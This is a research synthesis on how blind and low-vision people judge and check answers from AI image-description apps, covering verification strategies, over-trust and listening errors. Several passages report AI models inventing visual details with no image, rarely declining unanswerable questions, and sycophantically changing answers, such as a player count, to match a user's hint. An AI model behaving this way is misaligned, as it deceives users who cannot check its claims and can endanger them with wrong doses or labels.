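Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers" (*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, 2026). In the parcel example, a model guessed when it should have declined to answer, but one example can't show how often that happened. The models were also small ones from 2024, much weaker than those behind the main phone apps today.

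Stronger models have a similar weakness. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026) tested three frontier models on 2,079 questions. It altered answerable questions to create ones the models should decline. With ordinary prompts, the models rarely declined. They declined when the image or text they needed was missing, but attempted an answer when it was degraded or contradictory. Many blind people's photos are degraded, for example by a blurred label, so they are the kind that models are bad at declining.

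Most tests may overstate how well models recognize questions they can't answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that existing tests explicitly ask a model to identify such questions. A blind person might just ask "What's the dose?" without hinting that the print may be illegible.

One of the strongest models of late 2026 can still invent visual details when it has no image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model scored 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when they were included. One task asked what had created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported the answer. The model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. The researchers chose their examples from runs in which the invented answer passed, so the examples can't show how often the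 model declined to answer, even though they seem to conflict with the finding that models decline when an image is missing. They do show that a model can give a detailed answer without having seen the details, which matters to a listener who takes "broken logs" as a sign that the camera had a clear view.

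## When do blind users check a result, and what stops them?

Blind people tend to check an AI's answer when a mistake would be serious or when the answer conflicts with something they already know. They tend to accept it without checking when it sounds right and little depends on it. In cases between these, the decision depends largely on how much effort checking would take, which can be considerable for someone who can't see the object.

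For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023. Of these, 25 were totally blind (about half could perceive light) and one had low vision. Before the interview, each person sent in three examples of using an app, covering answers they felt confident about, unsure about and doubtful about. Participants checked results by testing an app on familiar things, using their other senses, asking a sighted person, or switching to another app or device. The researchers didn't count how many errors each method caught, so we can only infer its strengths and weaknesses from the examples.

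### Testing an app on familiar things

One participant used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant guessed that it had recognized one bottle of tequila, inferred that the next was tequila too, and made up the brand. Others had learned common text recognition errors. The software often reads "m" as "rn", so a web address ends in "dot corn". One participant who heard a snack's name read as "Heetos" knew at once that it was Cheetos.

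Tests like these take some time at the start but don't require anyone else's help. They reveal errors that an app makes repeatedly and show users which tasks to avoid using it for. Some participants had stopped using AI to look for stains on clothes or things they had dropped, because the app was likely to be wrong and they couldn't easily tell. This is safe, but it means they no longer get the app's help with those tasks.

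A test can't check the answer the user has just heard, though. It also prepares people for errors that sound odd, but many errors sound plausible. Seeing AI read the date "10/01" on one participant's work document as October 1st when it meant January 10th. "Dot corn" is obviously wrong, but October 1st is a plausible deadline. Test results also go out of date when the developer changes the model, which users usually don't notice.

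### Touch, sound and smell

One participant could shake a can and more or less tell beans from corn or tomatoes by the sound. Another heard that a package was "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but could feel corn on the cob under the cellophane. A third rejected Seeing AI's description of a shirt as "light blue" because the material felt like that of the lavender one.

These checks take seconds, and nobody else needs to know about them. They don't use the camera, so bad lighting or a thumb over the label can't spoil them. But they only work on things people have handled before, and only when they can feel or hear the difference. People can't tell two tins of the same size and shape apart by touch, or Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. Expiry dates, allergens and doses are usually given in ink alone. A cook can tell coffee from oregano by smell, but may have to open the packet first, and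 if a tin turns out to be the wrong one, it has already been opened.

The other senses can also be wrong. The owner of the shirt was "pretty sure" that it was lavender, but two shirts can be made of the same cloth, so touch may not tell them apart.

### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person can catch nearly every error that the other senses miss, and sometimes asking one takes little effort. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study worked in a school, where Be My AI reported a vending machine in the staff room. This seemed unlikely, so the participant waited for a colleague to finish talking, asked, and learned that there was one.

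Blind users often have nobody with them who could check a result. In *Say It My Way*, a study of Be My AI in daily life, participants were alone in 67% of the interactions they logged. They could have called a volunteer, but people seem reluctant to. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users. Many knew about the volunteer option in the Be My Eyes app but hesitated to use it. The quality of help varied, and people who had already spent time on a conversation with the AI didn't want to start again with a stranger. One woman said helpers sometimes assumed she couldn't do things, and described everything when she had asked for one small detail.

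Asking friends and family for help can strain their goodwill. *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier trial of a system that let blind people send photo questions to their friends. Users disliked it because it burdened their friends and made them look less independent. Sharing photos also risks privacy, since a blind person may not know what else is in the picture. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants reduced this risk by having their father show them where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the photo included the amount but not the account number.

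Independence is a good reason for blind users to prefer an AI app. It can also make them more likely to believe the app's descriptions, though it isn't evidence that those descriptions are right. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI. Even those who doubted AI in general tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because they valued not having to ask a sighted person.

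Sighted people also make mistakes. One of Tang and colleagues' participants recalled an online post about a photo that an AI had described as hands on a braille book. An agent at Aira, the service with trained sighted assistants, agreed with the description, but the object turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons (rows of small sweets stuck to paper). If the agent heard the AI's answer first, that may have made it easy to see a braille book. Asking "What are the hands touching?" would have been a better test than asking whether the description was right.

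### Waiting for someone to look

Some blind people would rather wait for a sighted person to check a result than act without that check. Zhao and colleagues interviewed 12 legally blind people who shared photos on Facebook, then gave six of them an experimental version of the app that described the photos on their phones. Over a week, the six used the descriptions to remember and organize their photos, but still hesitated to post one until a sighted person had looked at it.

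Six of the 12 interviewees worried that a bad or wrong photo would embarrass them or draw attention to their disability. One didn't want to post a beach picture in which she turned out to be wearing a wet T-shirt. Another had once posted a photo sideways, and when somebody told her, she was so embarrassed that she preferred not to post any more.

Distrust of the AI only partly explains this caution. The 2017 descriptions were short lists of what a photo might contain, and participants also wanted to know whether the photo was good, so they would still have needed to ask someone even if the list had been perfectly accurate. The caution does show that people who can't check a result have an alternative to accepting it. Waiting to ask a friend who visits is easier with a holiday photo, though, than in the middle of cooking.

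### Another app, or the same one again

A second app is always available, and using it doesn't bother a sighted helper. Alharbi and colleagues' participants moved between apps, between modes of the same app, and sometimes to older devices such as a portable scanner. This didn't always give them the right answer. One participant photographed a room and got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another. At least one of them was wrong, but the participant couldn't tell which. Another knew that Be My AI had put the buttons of a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't use Seeing AI to get the right order because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

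The best check of this kind used a phone call rather than a second AI. A participant who wanted to give family a work number for emergencies asked Be My AI to read the extension on the phone, then called that number and reached the school counsellor. Similarly, a participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues scanned the barcode on a tin, then listened for whether the AI's description matched. A barcode scanner looks the product up by its number, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake as a model interpreting a picture.

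Two AI models can make the same mistake, which makes their agreement harder to interpret. Suppose the first app is wrong 20% of the time, and the second agrees with 90% of its right answers. Let *r* be the chance that the second app repeats a wrong answer. Then the chance that an answer is wrong even though both apps gave it is

0.2*r* / (0.2*r* + 0.8 × 0.9)

If the apps rarely share errors and *r* is 5%, an answer they agree on is wrong about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% if *r* is 50% and to 20% if *r* is 90%, the same as before the user opened the second app.

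In 2023, Be My AI ran on GPT-4 while Seeing AI still used older recognition methods, so people who compared the two apps were comparing different kinds of system. Seeing AI has since added a multimodal model, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe both apps as using models like GPT-4V, so *r* has probably risen. Users can't easily find out which apps share a model. Different models can also make the same error, as three of the four did with the Sprite Zero in the product test. JAWS, a widely used screen reader, can fetch descriptions from two models at once, which makes the comparison quicker but doesn't make the models independent.

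Asking the same app again takes even less effort. Adnin and Das found that people repeated a question later or in a new chat to see whether the answer changed. A woman in *Say It My Way* asked about colours a couple of times, especially blacks, greys and navies. A participant in Sakib and colleagues' study took three or four photos from different angles and believed an object was a bottle after hearing "bottle" three times.

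A new photo can remove glare or bring a hidden word into view. Asking again about the same photo helps only if the error was partly due to chance. Adnin and Das sent their participants a picture of a man with a white cane in his right hand and a dog's lead in his left. Be My AI consistently swapped the two, so anyone who judged the description by its consistency would have believed it.

Users also question the app's answers. In *Say It My Way*, a man in a supermarket heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was actually $69.99. Be My AI corrected itself, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had re-examined the photo or just agreed with him. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, but Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole. Users therefore can't tell whether an answer is right by seeing if the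 app changes it when questioned.

Asking for evidence works a little better. One of Adnin and Das's participants asked Be My AI to prove that the dog in the picture was a guide dog. It replied that it had assumed so because of the white cane. A model can invent its reasons too, but this answer at least gave the user a reason to judge. The cane was weak evidence, because many blind people have pets and this dog wore no harness.

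### Which answers people check

Adnin and Das found that their participants weighed four things when deciding whether to check:

- **Context:** People checked more when the answer was for medical, financial or professional use, or when they were going to publish it.
- **Stakes:** Even within one job, some details matter more than others. On a food packet, an allergen or expiry date was worth checking, but the amount of seasoning wasn't.
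- **Verifiability:** People were less likely to check when it was hard to do, for example when no sighted person was around.
- **Believability:** People often didn't check an answer unless it seemed "fishy".

A blind user may check even a believable answer if it is about medicine, and may accept a slightly odd one if there is nobody to ask.

Believability is the weakest guide of the four because it only helps users catch errors that sound wrong. Several participants became suspicious when told of a Rottweiler working as a guide dog, but one woman had no such clue when Be My AI described a raincoat with a pattern of clouds and raindrops as having hearts and stars on it.

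Participants in *Say It My Way* checked what the AI told them about where things were more often than they checked the text it read. They could test a location by walking over and reaching out. They generally trusted text if it matched what they expected, though for medicine labels, test dates and medical reports they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. One woman trusted what the app read from packages because she assumed it "would not invent information".

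This is nearly the opposite of what would be most useful. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app did worst on questions about text and graphics. The two studies used different apps and different people, so the comparison is loose. But it makes sense that people check least where checking is hardest. Small print is hard for the models to read, and users can't check it by touch.

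Tang and colleagues give a more favourable picture of users. Their participants, interviewed between April and September 2024, treated all information as provisional, whether it came from an AI or a person. They looked for answers that were "good enough" for the job rather than certain. One man used AI to choose photos to share, and didn't mind if it mistook a palm for another type of tree as long as he could tell whether the picture showed scenery or people. Another avoided using AI for work unless he already had some idea of the answer. A third almost microwaved a package he thought was a hot pie, but checked and found that it was macaroni and cheese.

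Even careful checking can miss errors when every check relies on the same app. One of the researchers, who is blind, asked Be My AI to describe the control panel of a radiator. He switched the buttons on and off to see whether the description changed, and he reworded his questions. When he later asked his partner, he found that the app had kept giving details that didn't match the panel, such as a green power button when the button wasn't lit. He called this a turning point in how far he trusted the app.

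### When is a check worth the trouble?

The first section gave a rule for skipping a check that always works. Most of the checks above don't, so the rule needs another term. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *k* the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

*e* × *k* × *L* > *C*

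The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer would cost the cook 20 minutes, and that a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. She feels that the app is wrong about 5% of the time, so she expects the check to save

0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes

That is less than two minutes, so she skips it. But the app is really wrong 20% of the time, and the true saving is

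0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2 minutes

The check was worth making, because she loses an average of 1.2 minutes each time she skips it. Her reasoning was sound, but her estimate was too low. Experience won't correct it, because she can't count the errors she never notices.

Her mistake changes her decision only when the loss is between 12.5 and 50 minutes, as with a spoiled dinner or a missed bus. At the true error rate, the check is worthwhile once the loss is above 12.5 minutes, but at the rate she estimates, it seems worthwhile only above 50. She is right to skip the check when the loss is smaller than 12.5 minutes, and she makes it despite her bad estimate when the loss is larger than 50.

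Some people think errors are so rare that almost no possible loss would justify a check. Two of Adnin and Das's participants thought ChatGPT was right about 90% of the time on high-level details, but a third participant said 99.999%. Someone who believed that about a photo app would make the cook's two-minute check only if the possible loss were more than 250,000 minutes, or nearly six months. He was probably exaggerating, and he was talking about text rather than photos, but people use figures like this to explain why they don't check.

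Asking for help can be unpleasant as well as slow. If the cook dislikes it so much that she would give up ten minutes to avoid it, then *C* is at least ten. With the same loss and catch rate, she should then ask only if she thinks the app is wrong more than 62% of the time, and an app that unreliable might not be worth using. No researcher seems to have measured how blind users weigh these factors, so the rule is better for seeing what would change a decision than for predicting one.

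### A seat, some cheese and a box of tablets

On a plane, the app gave a participant in the diary study the wrong seat number. This caused confusion during boarding, and he gave the app the lowest satisfaction score. Asking a crew member would probably have prevented the confusion. But the mistake became clear quickly and caused only some inconvenience, and he learned something about the app.

Suppose the cook asks whether a piece of cheese has gone mouldy, and hears that it looks fine. Smelling it is easy but will miss a small patch of mould. If she eats mouldy cheese, she may get an upset stomach and may blame something else she ate. Tablets are a worse case because the app in the diary study got some doses wrong, and two strengths of a medicine can come in boxes that feel the same.

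Here are the three cases with invented numbers, in minutes:

| | Chance of error | Check | Chance it catches the error | Loss | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline seat | 20% | Ask the crew | 95% | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Mouldy cheese | 20% | Smell it | 50% | 60 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Dose of a medicine | 5% | Call a pharmacist | 95% | 2,880 (two days in hospital) | 137 | 10 |

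Asking about the seat is only just worthwhile, so a shy passenger could reasonably not ask. Smelling the cheese is clearly worthwhile, but if it smells fine, there is still about an 11% chance that it is mouldy. A five-minute video call that caught 90% of the remaining errors would save about six minutes, so it would barely be worth making. She could also throw the cheese away.

With the tablets, the call would be worth making even if the app misread only one dose in 270, so a user who greatly underestimates the app's errors should still call. Asking the app again is also worth doing, because it takes a few seconds and might catch a few wrong doses, but it isn't enough, because most of the original risk remains when the user takes the tablet. When several checks are available, she should choose the one whose benefit most exceeds the effort it takes, and for medicines that will usually mean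 asking a person.

Blind users mostly say they are more careful with AI answers when the stakes are high. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a soda was Coke or Pepsi, and two participants in *Say It My Way* left medicines to sighted helpers. But people may act differently from what they say. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a first analysis of 60 entries by six people in the diary study, found that they trusted the app in high-stakes situations such as getting advice on medical doses. The researchers had told everyone at the start not to make critical decisions based on the AI's answers alone. The participants may still have checked before taking anything, but the finding suggests that high stakes alone don't make people doubt an answer.

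### Is "over-trust" a fair word?

Calling this over-trust can sound like blaming the user. A blind person alone with a tin may have no adequate way to check what the AI says it is, and it seems unfair to fault her for not checking. Alharbi and colleagues raise a related concern, asking whether blind people should have to check AI at all, or would want to, when developers have mostly trained the models on sighted people's data.

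Tang and colleagues question the word for a different reason. They write that earlier research found signs of over-trust, but that distrust is now more common as people learn about AI's limitations. One study they cite for this, by Adnin and Das, is an odd choice because it found that participants generally played down how likely and how serious hallucinations were. The spreadsheet study by Perera and colleagues also suggests that people can distrust AI in general but still believe a particular answer.

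The objection about blame is the stronger one, but it applies only if over-trust is treated as a fault, which the definition at the start doesn't do. The cook who skipped the two-minute check because she thought the app was wrong 5% of the time over-trusted it, though her reasoning wasn't careless. A second cook, for whom any check would take ten minutes, might also skip it, but she isn't over-trusting the app if she knows the true figure is 20%. Both accept the same wrong answers and lose the same 20 minutes. Accepting an answer can be reasonable and still do harm, and being reasonable doesn't reduce the harm when the answer is about tablets.

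The second cook needs an easier way to check, but the first might not use one even if she had it, because she doesn't think she needs it. The people who told Hong and Kacorri that they believed their apps, or would notice a mistake anyway, sound like the first cook. The objection still partly applies to them, though, because they might not have believed their apps so readily if they had been able to check more of their earlier results.

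## How do people judge a description they cannot compare with the image?

Blind and low-vision people often judge a description by whether it fits what they already know. A wrong description can fit too, and when one doesn't, people may find a way to reconcile it with what they know.

MacLeod, Bennett, Morris and colleagues observed this in six blind Twitter users in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). Later papers usually cite this study for the claim that blind people trust AI descriptions too much.

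### Six people and 14 tweets

The participants were 24 to 57 years old. Four had been blind since birth, and the other two could perceive a little light. Each used a screen reader to go through 14 tweets with pictures that Microsoft software had captioned, thinking aloud as they went. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were right but left out something important, and four were completely wrong.

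The researchers told participants beforehand that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong. They also explained the warnings that captions could include, such as "I'm not really confident, but I think it's".

Participants still tended to believe the captions. One woman said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference." She said she would change her mind if a sighted person beside her told her the picture showed something else.

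### Explaining a mismatch away

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that she wanted to prove wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd, but according to the caption, it was probably a man doing a trick on a skateboard at night.

A 56-year-old woman accepted the caption's description of a man on a skateboard and looked for a connection with the tweet. The caption didn't mention his age, but she said it would make more sense if he was old, because an old man on a skateboard would show that his best days weren't over. She drew on her own life to support this, calling herself "an old lady" and saying she had seen people in their 90s do amazing things.

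Another tweet, from the *New York Times*, read, "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?" The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, edited so that one had his arm around the other. The caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man concluded that she was a tennis player and might be gay. Another couldn't think of a connection but didn't doubt the racquet. He became curious about the article and expected it to explain the connection. He later said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball, so he could imagine only a small error.

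These explanations are reasonable if captions are rarely wrong. Suppose that 90% of wrong captions clash with their tweets, and 10% of correct ones do too. If 40 of 140 captions were wrong, the same share as the complete errors among the study's 14, then 36 wrong captions and 10 correct ones would clash. The caption would be wrong in 78% of those 46 clashes. But someone who thinks that only 2% of captions are wrong would expect an error in just 16% of clashes, and would sensibly look for another explanation first. The warning didn't include an error rate, so participants could believe it and still underestimate how often the captions were wrong.

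The study is weaker evidence than its many citations suggest. MacLeod and colleagues didn't report how many of the wrong captions each person believed, so there is no rate to compare with the 54% in the grocery study. Thinking aloud also encourages people to come up with explanations, and "maybe she's gay" is a guess rather than a firm belief. Participants had nothing at stake in their answers, and real tweets often come with odd pictures. One participant said he trusted captions less when he couldn't see how they related to the tweet. A follow-up experiment on how to word captions had 100 participants, but the examples of people explaining errors away come from these six people.

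### What people say about checking

The woman who imagined the old skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50%. She also said she never retweeted a photo without asking her daughter what was in it, and that her daughter was getting tired of this. Yet she said of the Clinton tweet, "I probably would have just retweeted it." She thought her friends would have asked whether she was supporting Clinton.

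She didn't retweet anything, so the mismatch is between what she said about her habits and what she said about a particular tweet. The second statement is probably the better guide to her behaviour, because it was specific and didn't flatter her.

A similar gap appears with newer models. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, the 15 participants first rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at an average of 4.56 out of 7. They then rated single descriptions of particular images at 5.78, even though the researchers had chosen images that were hard to describe reliably. The two questions weren't identical, which may explain part of the difference.

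People can also change their habits without changing how they see themselves. A participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after it had repeatedly been right. Someone like her could still sincerely say that she checks.

### Why a good fit proves little

Researchers call the fit between a description and its context congruence. Besides letting plausible errors through, it can make people doubt true descriptions that sound absurd. These four captions come from the tweets in MacLeod and colleagues' follow-up experiment:

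| | Fits the tweet | Fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| **Right caption** | A close-up of a sandwich, for a tweet about terrible sandwiches | A table with plates of food and Donald Trump, for a tweet about political events (a cut-out of his head lay on the table) |
| **Wrong caption** | A bear swimming, for a tweet about wildlife photos (it was two otters) | A horse on a green field, for a tweet about an alligator on a golf course (it was the alligator) |

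A listener who judged by fit alone would accept the bear and might doubt the Trump caption. The software's confidence score wouldn't have helped much, since it was 98% for the horse.

How much a good fit should reassure someone depends on how often the tool's wrong answers also fit. Suppose the cook's app is wrong 20% of the time and 90% of its right answers fit. If only 10% of its wrong answers fit, an answer that fits has about a 3% chance of being wrong, so the test is very useful. If 80% of its wrong answers fit, the chance is 18%, barely below the 20% she started with.

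### When a conversation starts from a wrong caption

Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017), in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, found that asking a sighted person questions didn't always clear up a misunderstanding completely. They recruited 235 online workers and put them in pairs to discuss 85 tweets, with three conversations per tweet, or 255 in total. One worker in each pair could see the tweet's picture. The other couldn't, and had to ask questions and then write a description of it. This second worker started with no caption, a software-generated caption or a caption that a person had corrected.

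Other workers then rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each description would be to visually impaired people, once before seeing the picture and again afterwards. A large drop in the rating means the description had sounded better than it was.

| Description | Before seeing the picture | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software's caption, no conversation | 2.91 | 1.85 | −1.06 |
| After a conversation that began with no caption | 3.70 | 3.65 | −0.05 |
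| After a conversation that began with the software's caption | 3.92 | 3.64 | −0.28 |
| After a conversation that began with a corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 | +0.02 |

Conversation undid most of the harm. After seeing the picture, raters scored descriptions that began with the software's caption almost the same as those that began with nothing (3.64 and 3.65). But before seeing it, they had rated the first group highest of the three, and its ratings then fell the most. The drop was significantly larger than for conversations that began with a corrected caption (*p* = 0.003).

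Salisbury and colleagues concluded that giving people no caption is often better than giving them a wrong one. The final scores don't support this very well, since they were equal and the paper reports no significant difference between them. But the averages combine good and bad captions, so they may hide a larger effect of the bad ones.

The researchers suggest that a wrong caption leads people to ask the wrong questions. For example, someone told that the Clinton picture shows a skateboarder might ask whether the person is a man or a woman. Helpers had instructions to answer questions without volunteering a full description, so a helper could truthfully answer "a woman" and leave the mistake about the skateboard uncorrected. In another version of the task, sighted workers answered eight standard questions about each picture, such as who its main subjects were. Descriptions based on those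 answers scored 4.10 after the raters saw the picture, the highest of any method. This fits the researchers' explanation, though the standard questions may also have produced more information.

The workers who couldn't see the picture were presumably sighted, so the main experiment shows what happens when anyone has to rely on a caption. Seven blind and visually impaired people then tried the task with three tweets each, starting from the software's captions. The scores for their descriptions barely dropped, from 3.83 to 3.80. This doesn't show that blind people recover better from a bad caption, because there were only 21 conversations and a researcher was the helper in each. So the evidence for a lasting misunderstanding comes almost entirely from sighted people.

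### Errors that fit

The errors of 2016 were often ridiculous, whereas the wrong doses and addresses in the diary study sounded plausible. For example, one participant asked the app whether there was any blue mould on his cheese. It answered that there was no visible blue mould, but a friend who was with him saw the mould.

Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2025) measured such errors more systematically in *SceneScout*. They built a tool that uses a multimodal model to describe street photos, so that blind and low-vision people can explore a place before going there. Ten blind and low-vision people tried it, and the researchers checked more than 550 sentences from its descriptions. They found 72% correct, 14% partly correct and 8% wrong, and couldn't verify the rest. About 40% of the errors were plausible details that weren't in the photo, such as pedestrian signals at a crossing that had none.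 Another 19% were factual errors such as misread text, 16% confused directions such as left and right, and 16% were wholly invented objects.

A description of a crossing with signals fits nearly any city. The participants caught errors like these mainly when they knew the place. One heard that a street was Figueroa Avenue and realized there was no such street nearby. Another trusted a description because it matched an area he knew, though he added that his "sample size isn't big enough" to judge the tool. Participants in *StreetReaderAI* (2025), a study of a similar tool, had less knowledge to check descriptions against because the researchers chose unfamiliar places. The 11 blind and low-vision people made 1,053 requests to the AI, relied on it heavily and sometimes struggled to tell whether its answers were true.

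Without such knowledge, people may judge an answer by how it is written. One participant in *Surfacing Variations* considered a description of a chart about alcohol in Taylor Swift's songs very reliable because it "sounded more factual" and didn't use words like "perhaps". The description was one of the least accurate in the study. Participants mostly doubted descriptions that had little detail or sounded hesitant, so they could miss errors in detailed, confident ones. The same paper cites evidence that BLV people find fluent wrong answers more plausible than sighted people do.

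People who know a subject can spot a false answer even when it is detailed. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of AI help with software, a blind computer user described an answer that "looks detailed" but included a keyboard shortcut the user knew "for a fact" didn't exist.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Twitter study with a current model, but a study of instruction manuals offers a rough parallel, though it involved errors in text instructions rather than image descriptions. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and operated products using AI-rewritten instructions. When the instructions mentioned parts that didn't exist, such as two curved mesh panels or a slider for a.m. and p.m., participants went looking for them. They had accepted the text and were trying to make the object match it, much as the woman on Twitter had made the skateboarder old.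 But when the AI explained the wrong step, such as how to secure panel F when they had asked about panels A and D, they usually noticed, because they could compare the answer with their request.

### When the AI agrees with the user

Fit with the user's expectations is an even weaker test if the model adjusts its answer to match them. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of sycophancy, includes a picture of three football players. Two models counted the players correctly when asked neutrally, but both answered two when the question included a hint that there were two. The details can change along with the conclusion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for cases where a model works out the correct answer and then reinterprets the image to suit the user's mistaken belief.

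If a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to match what the cook expected, the match is no evidence that the answer is right. She may feel that the app has independently confirmed her guess when it has only repeated it.

No study seems to have measured how much this changes what BLV users believe, but *SceneScout* covers a similar situation. In one of its modes, users first said what they were looking for in a neighbourhood. The descriptions then used more subjective words, such as "quiet" and "well-kept", mainly in passages meant to address the user's request. One participant asked how the AI could know that an area was quiet and suspected that it was "making that up". He knew that a photo doesn't record noise, but a false detail about something visible would have been harder to question.

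The wording of an answer may not reveal that the model is guessing. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested what models do when the image is blank. Many refused to answer, and the more accurate models invented answers less often. But of the 25 invented answers that people examined, 20 gave no sign that the image had been blank.

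## Does hearing the answer make errors harder to catch?

Listening probably makes some errors harder to catch, especially in long answers and among words that sound alike. But the best evidence comes from people checking their own dictation by ear, who knew what the text should say. A blind cook who asks an AI to identify a tin doesn't know the right answer, so reading a wrong one in braille would often not help her reject it.

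Her difficulty has several possible sources. She can't see the tin, she hears the answer instead of reading it, and the answer may sound very sure. These usually occur together, so it's easy to blame one for the effect of another. Comparing four cooks would separate the first two:

| | Can see the tin | Can't see the tin |
|---|---|---|
| **Hears the answer** | A sighted cook with a voice assistant | A blind cook with speech |
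| **Reads the answer** | A sighted cook looking at her phone | A blind cook with a braille display |

Speech would explain the difference if the braille reader caught more errors than the blind listener. If both missed the same errors, the main problem would be that neither can see the tin. The answer's confidence can vary in all four boxes, because "definitely chickpeas" is as confident a claim in braille as it is in speech.

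### How speech can hide an error

Speech is sequential and transient. *Just Speak It* (2021), a paper on editing text by voice, cites earlier findings that these features add to the mental burden and lead to more editing errors. Suppose an app says that a ready meal is a single portion and, four sentences later, that it serves four. A listener has to remember the first statement to notice the conflict, whereas a reader can look back and compare the two. The listener can replay the answer, but she would do so only if she already suspected an error.

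Some errors can't be heard because the wrong word sounds the same as the right one. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of dictation software that writes "lost my site" for "lost my sight". Braille would show the difference at once, but a listener would need the screen reader to spell out the word letter by letter, which is too slow to do for every word.

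### Sighted people checking dictation

In *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, Hong and Findlater (2018) tested how well people catch speech recognition errors by ear. In the first experiment, 24 sighted people, half of them native English speakers, read short phrases aloud to a tablet. A synthetic voice then read back what the software had recognized, and they pointed out any differences. They found only 44% of the errors, and about a fifth of the errors they reported weren't errors. Hong's dissertation describes the experiments in more detail.

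The listeners missed more than half of the errors, even though the correct phrase stayed on the screen while they listened. This doesn't prove that listening is worse than reading, because nobody read the recognized text for comparison. The kinds of errors they missed are better evidence. In 107 of the 183 errors that native speakers missed, a run of words had blended into similar-sounding words, such as "stormy doubles" for "storm redoubles". Such mistakes are hard to overlook in print. Other errors, such as "awhile" for "a while", were so trivial that missing them would rarely matter.

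Hong and Findlater then altered the audio in three online experiments. In one, 52 people found between 48% and 67% of the errors, depending on the speed and the pauses between words. They found fewer at 300 words a minute than at 100 or 200. Even pauses of one millisecond helped, probably because they stopped the synthetic voice from running words together. At 200 words a minute, pauses of 150 milliseconds raised the share of errors found by about a third but nearly doubled the playing time.

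In an experiment with 30 people, hearing each phrase twice added about three seconds per phrase but made no significant difference to the errors they found. This is evidence against the idea that people miss errors mainly because they hear the speech only once, at least for phrases of ten words or fewer.

Blind people often listen to faster speech than the participants in these experiments did. Seven of the 12 blind people in the 2020 study preferred a voice faster than the phone's default. But that paper cites evidence that blind people understand fast synthetic speech better than sighted people do, so 300 words a minute may interfere less with their ability to catch errors.

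### Blind listeners missed as many errors

Hong and colleagues expected blind people's experience with screen readers to help them. They compared 12 blind and 12 sighted people, who made up short messages for everyday situations, such as asking a sick housemate whether he needed anything from the shops. Participants dictated each message to an iPhone with a blank screen, heard the recognized text once at 175 words a minute, and reported any errors. Over 30 messages each, the results were:

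| Share of errors | Blind listeners | Sighted listeners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found the wrong word | 42.3% | 38.5% |
| Noticed a problem but couldn't say exactly what | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Missed | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Later papers often quote the 42% and 38%, which are the errors people found, not the ones they missed.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.53), but the study was too small to show that they were equally good at finding errors. The results are consistent with blind people finding up to 16 percentage points more errors than sighted people, or up to 8 points fewer. The blind participants were much older, with an average age of 50 against 22, and one had some hearing loss. The sighted group's younger ears may have offset the blind group's practice.

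Similar sounds explain only part of the problem. The two groups together found 37% of the errors that sounded like the intended words, but still only 45% of those that didn't, such as "of years" for "we are". They noticed 59% of missing words and just 18% of words the software had added. The 18% is discouraging because an added word in a dictated message is a little like an invented detail in an image description.

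Errors in names were among the easiest to find, at 65%. Someone who has just said "Carol" has a good chance of noticing "Cara", but if they ask an app who a letter is from and it misreads "Carol" as "Cara", the answer may sound fine.

Participants had more trouble finding errors in longer messages. They also dictated three answers to open questions, which averaged 53 words compared with 23 for the shorter messages, and found only 25% of the errors in them. One blind woman, describing her difficulty remembering errors, said that "anything in the middle was fuzzy". Length may not be the only cause, since the long messages came last and contained more errors. But a description from a multimodal model can easily run to 50 words, and someone who compares several by ear has even more to remember.

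Neither group realized how many errors it was missing. For more than 96% of the short messages, participants felt certain or very certain that they had found every error. They found a smaller share of errors when they were very certain (37%) than when they were certain (46%). Nearly everyone with experience reviewing dictation had said beforehand that it wasn't hard.

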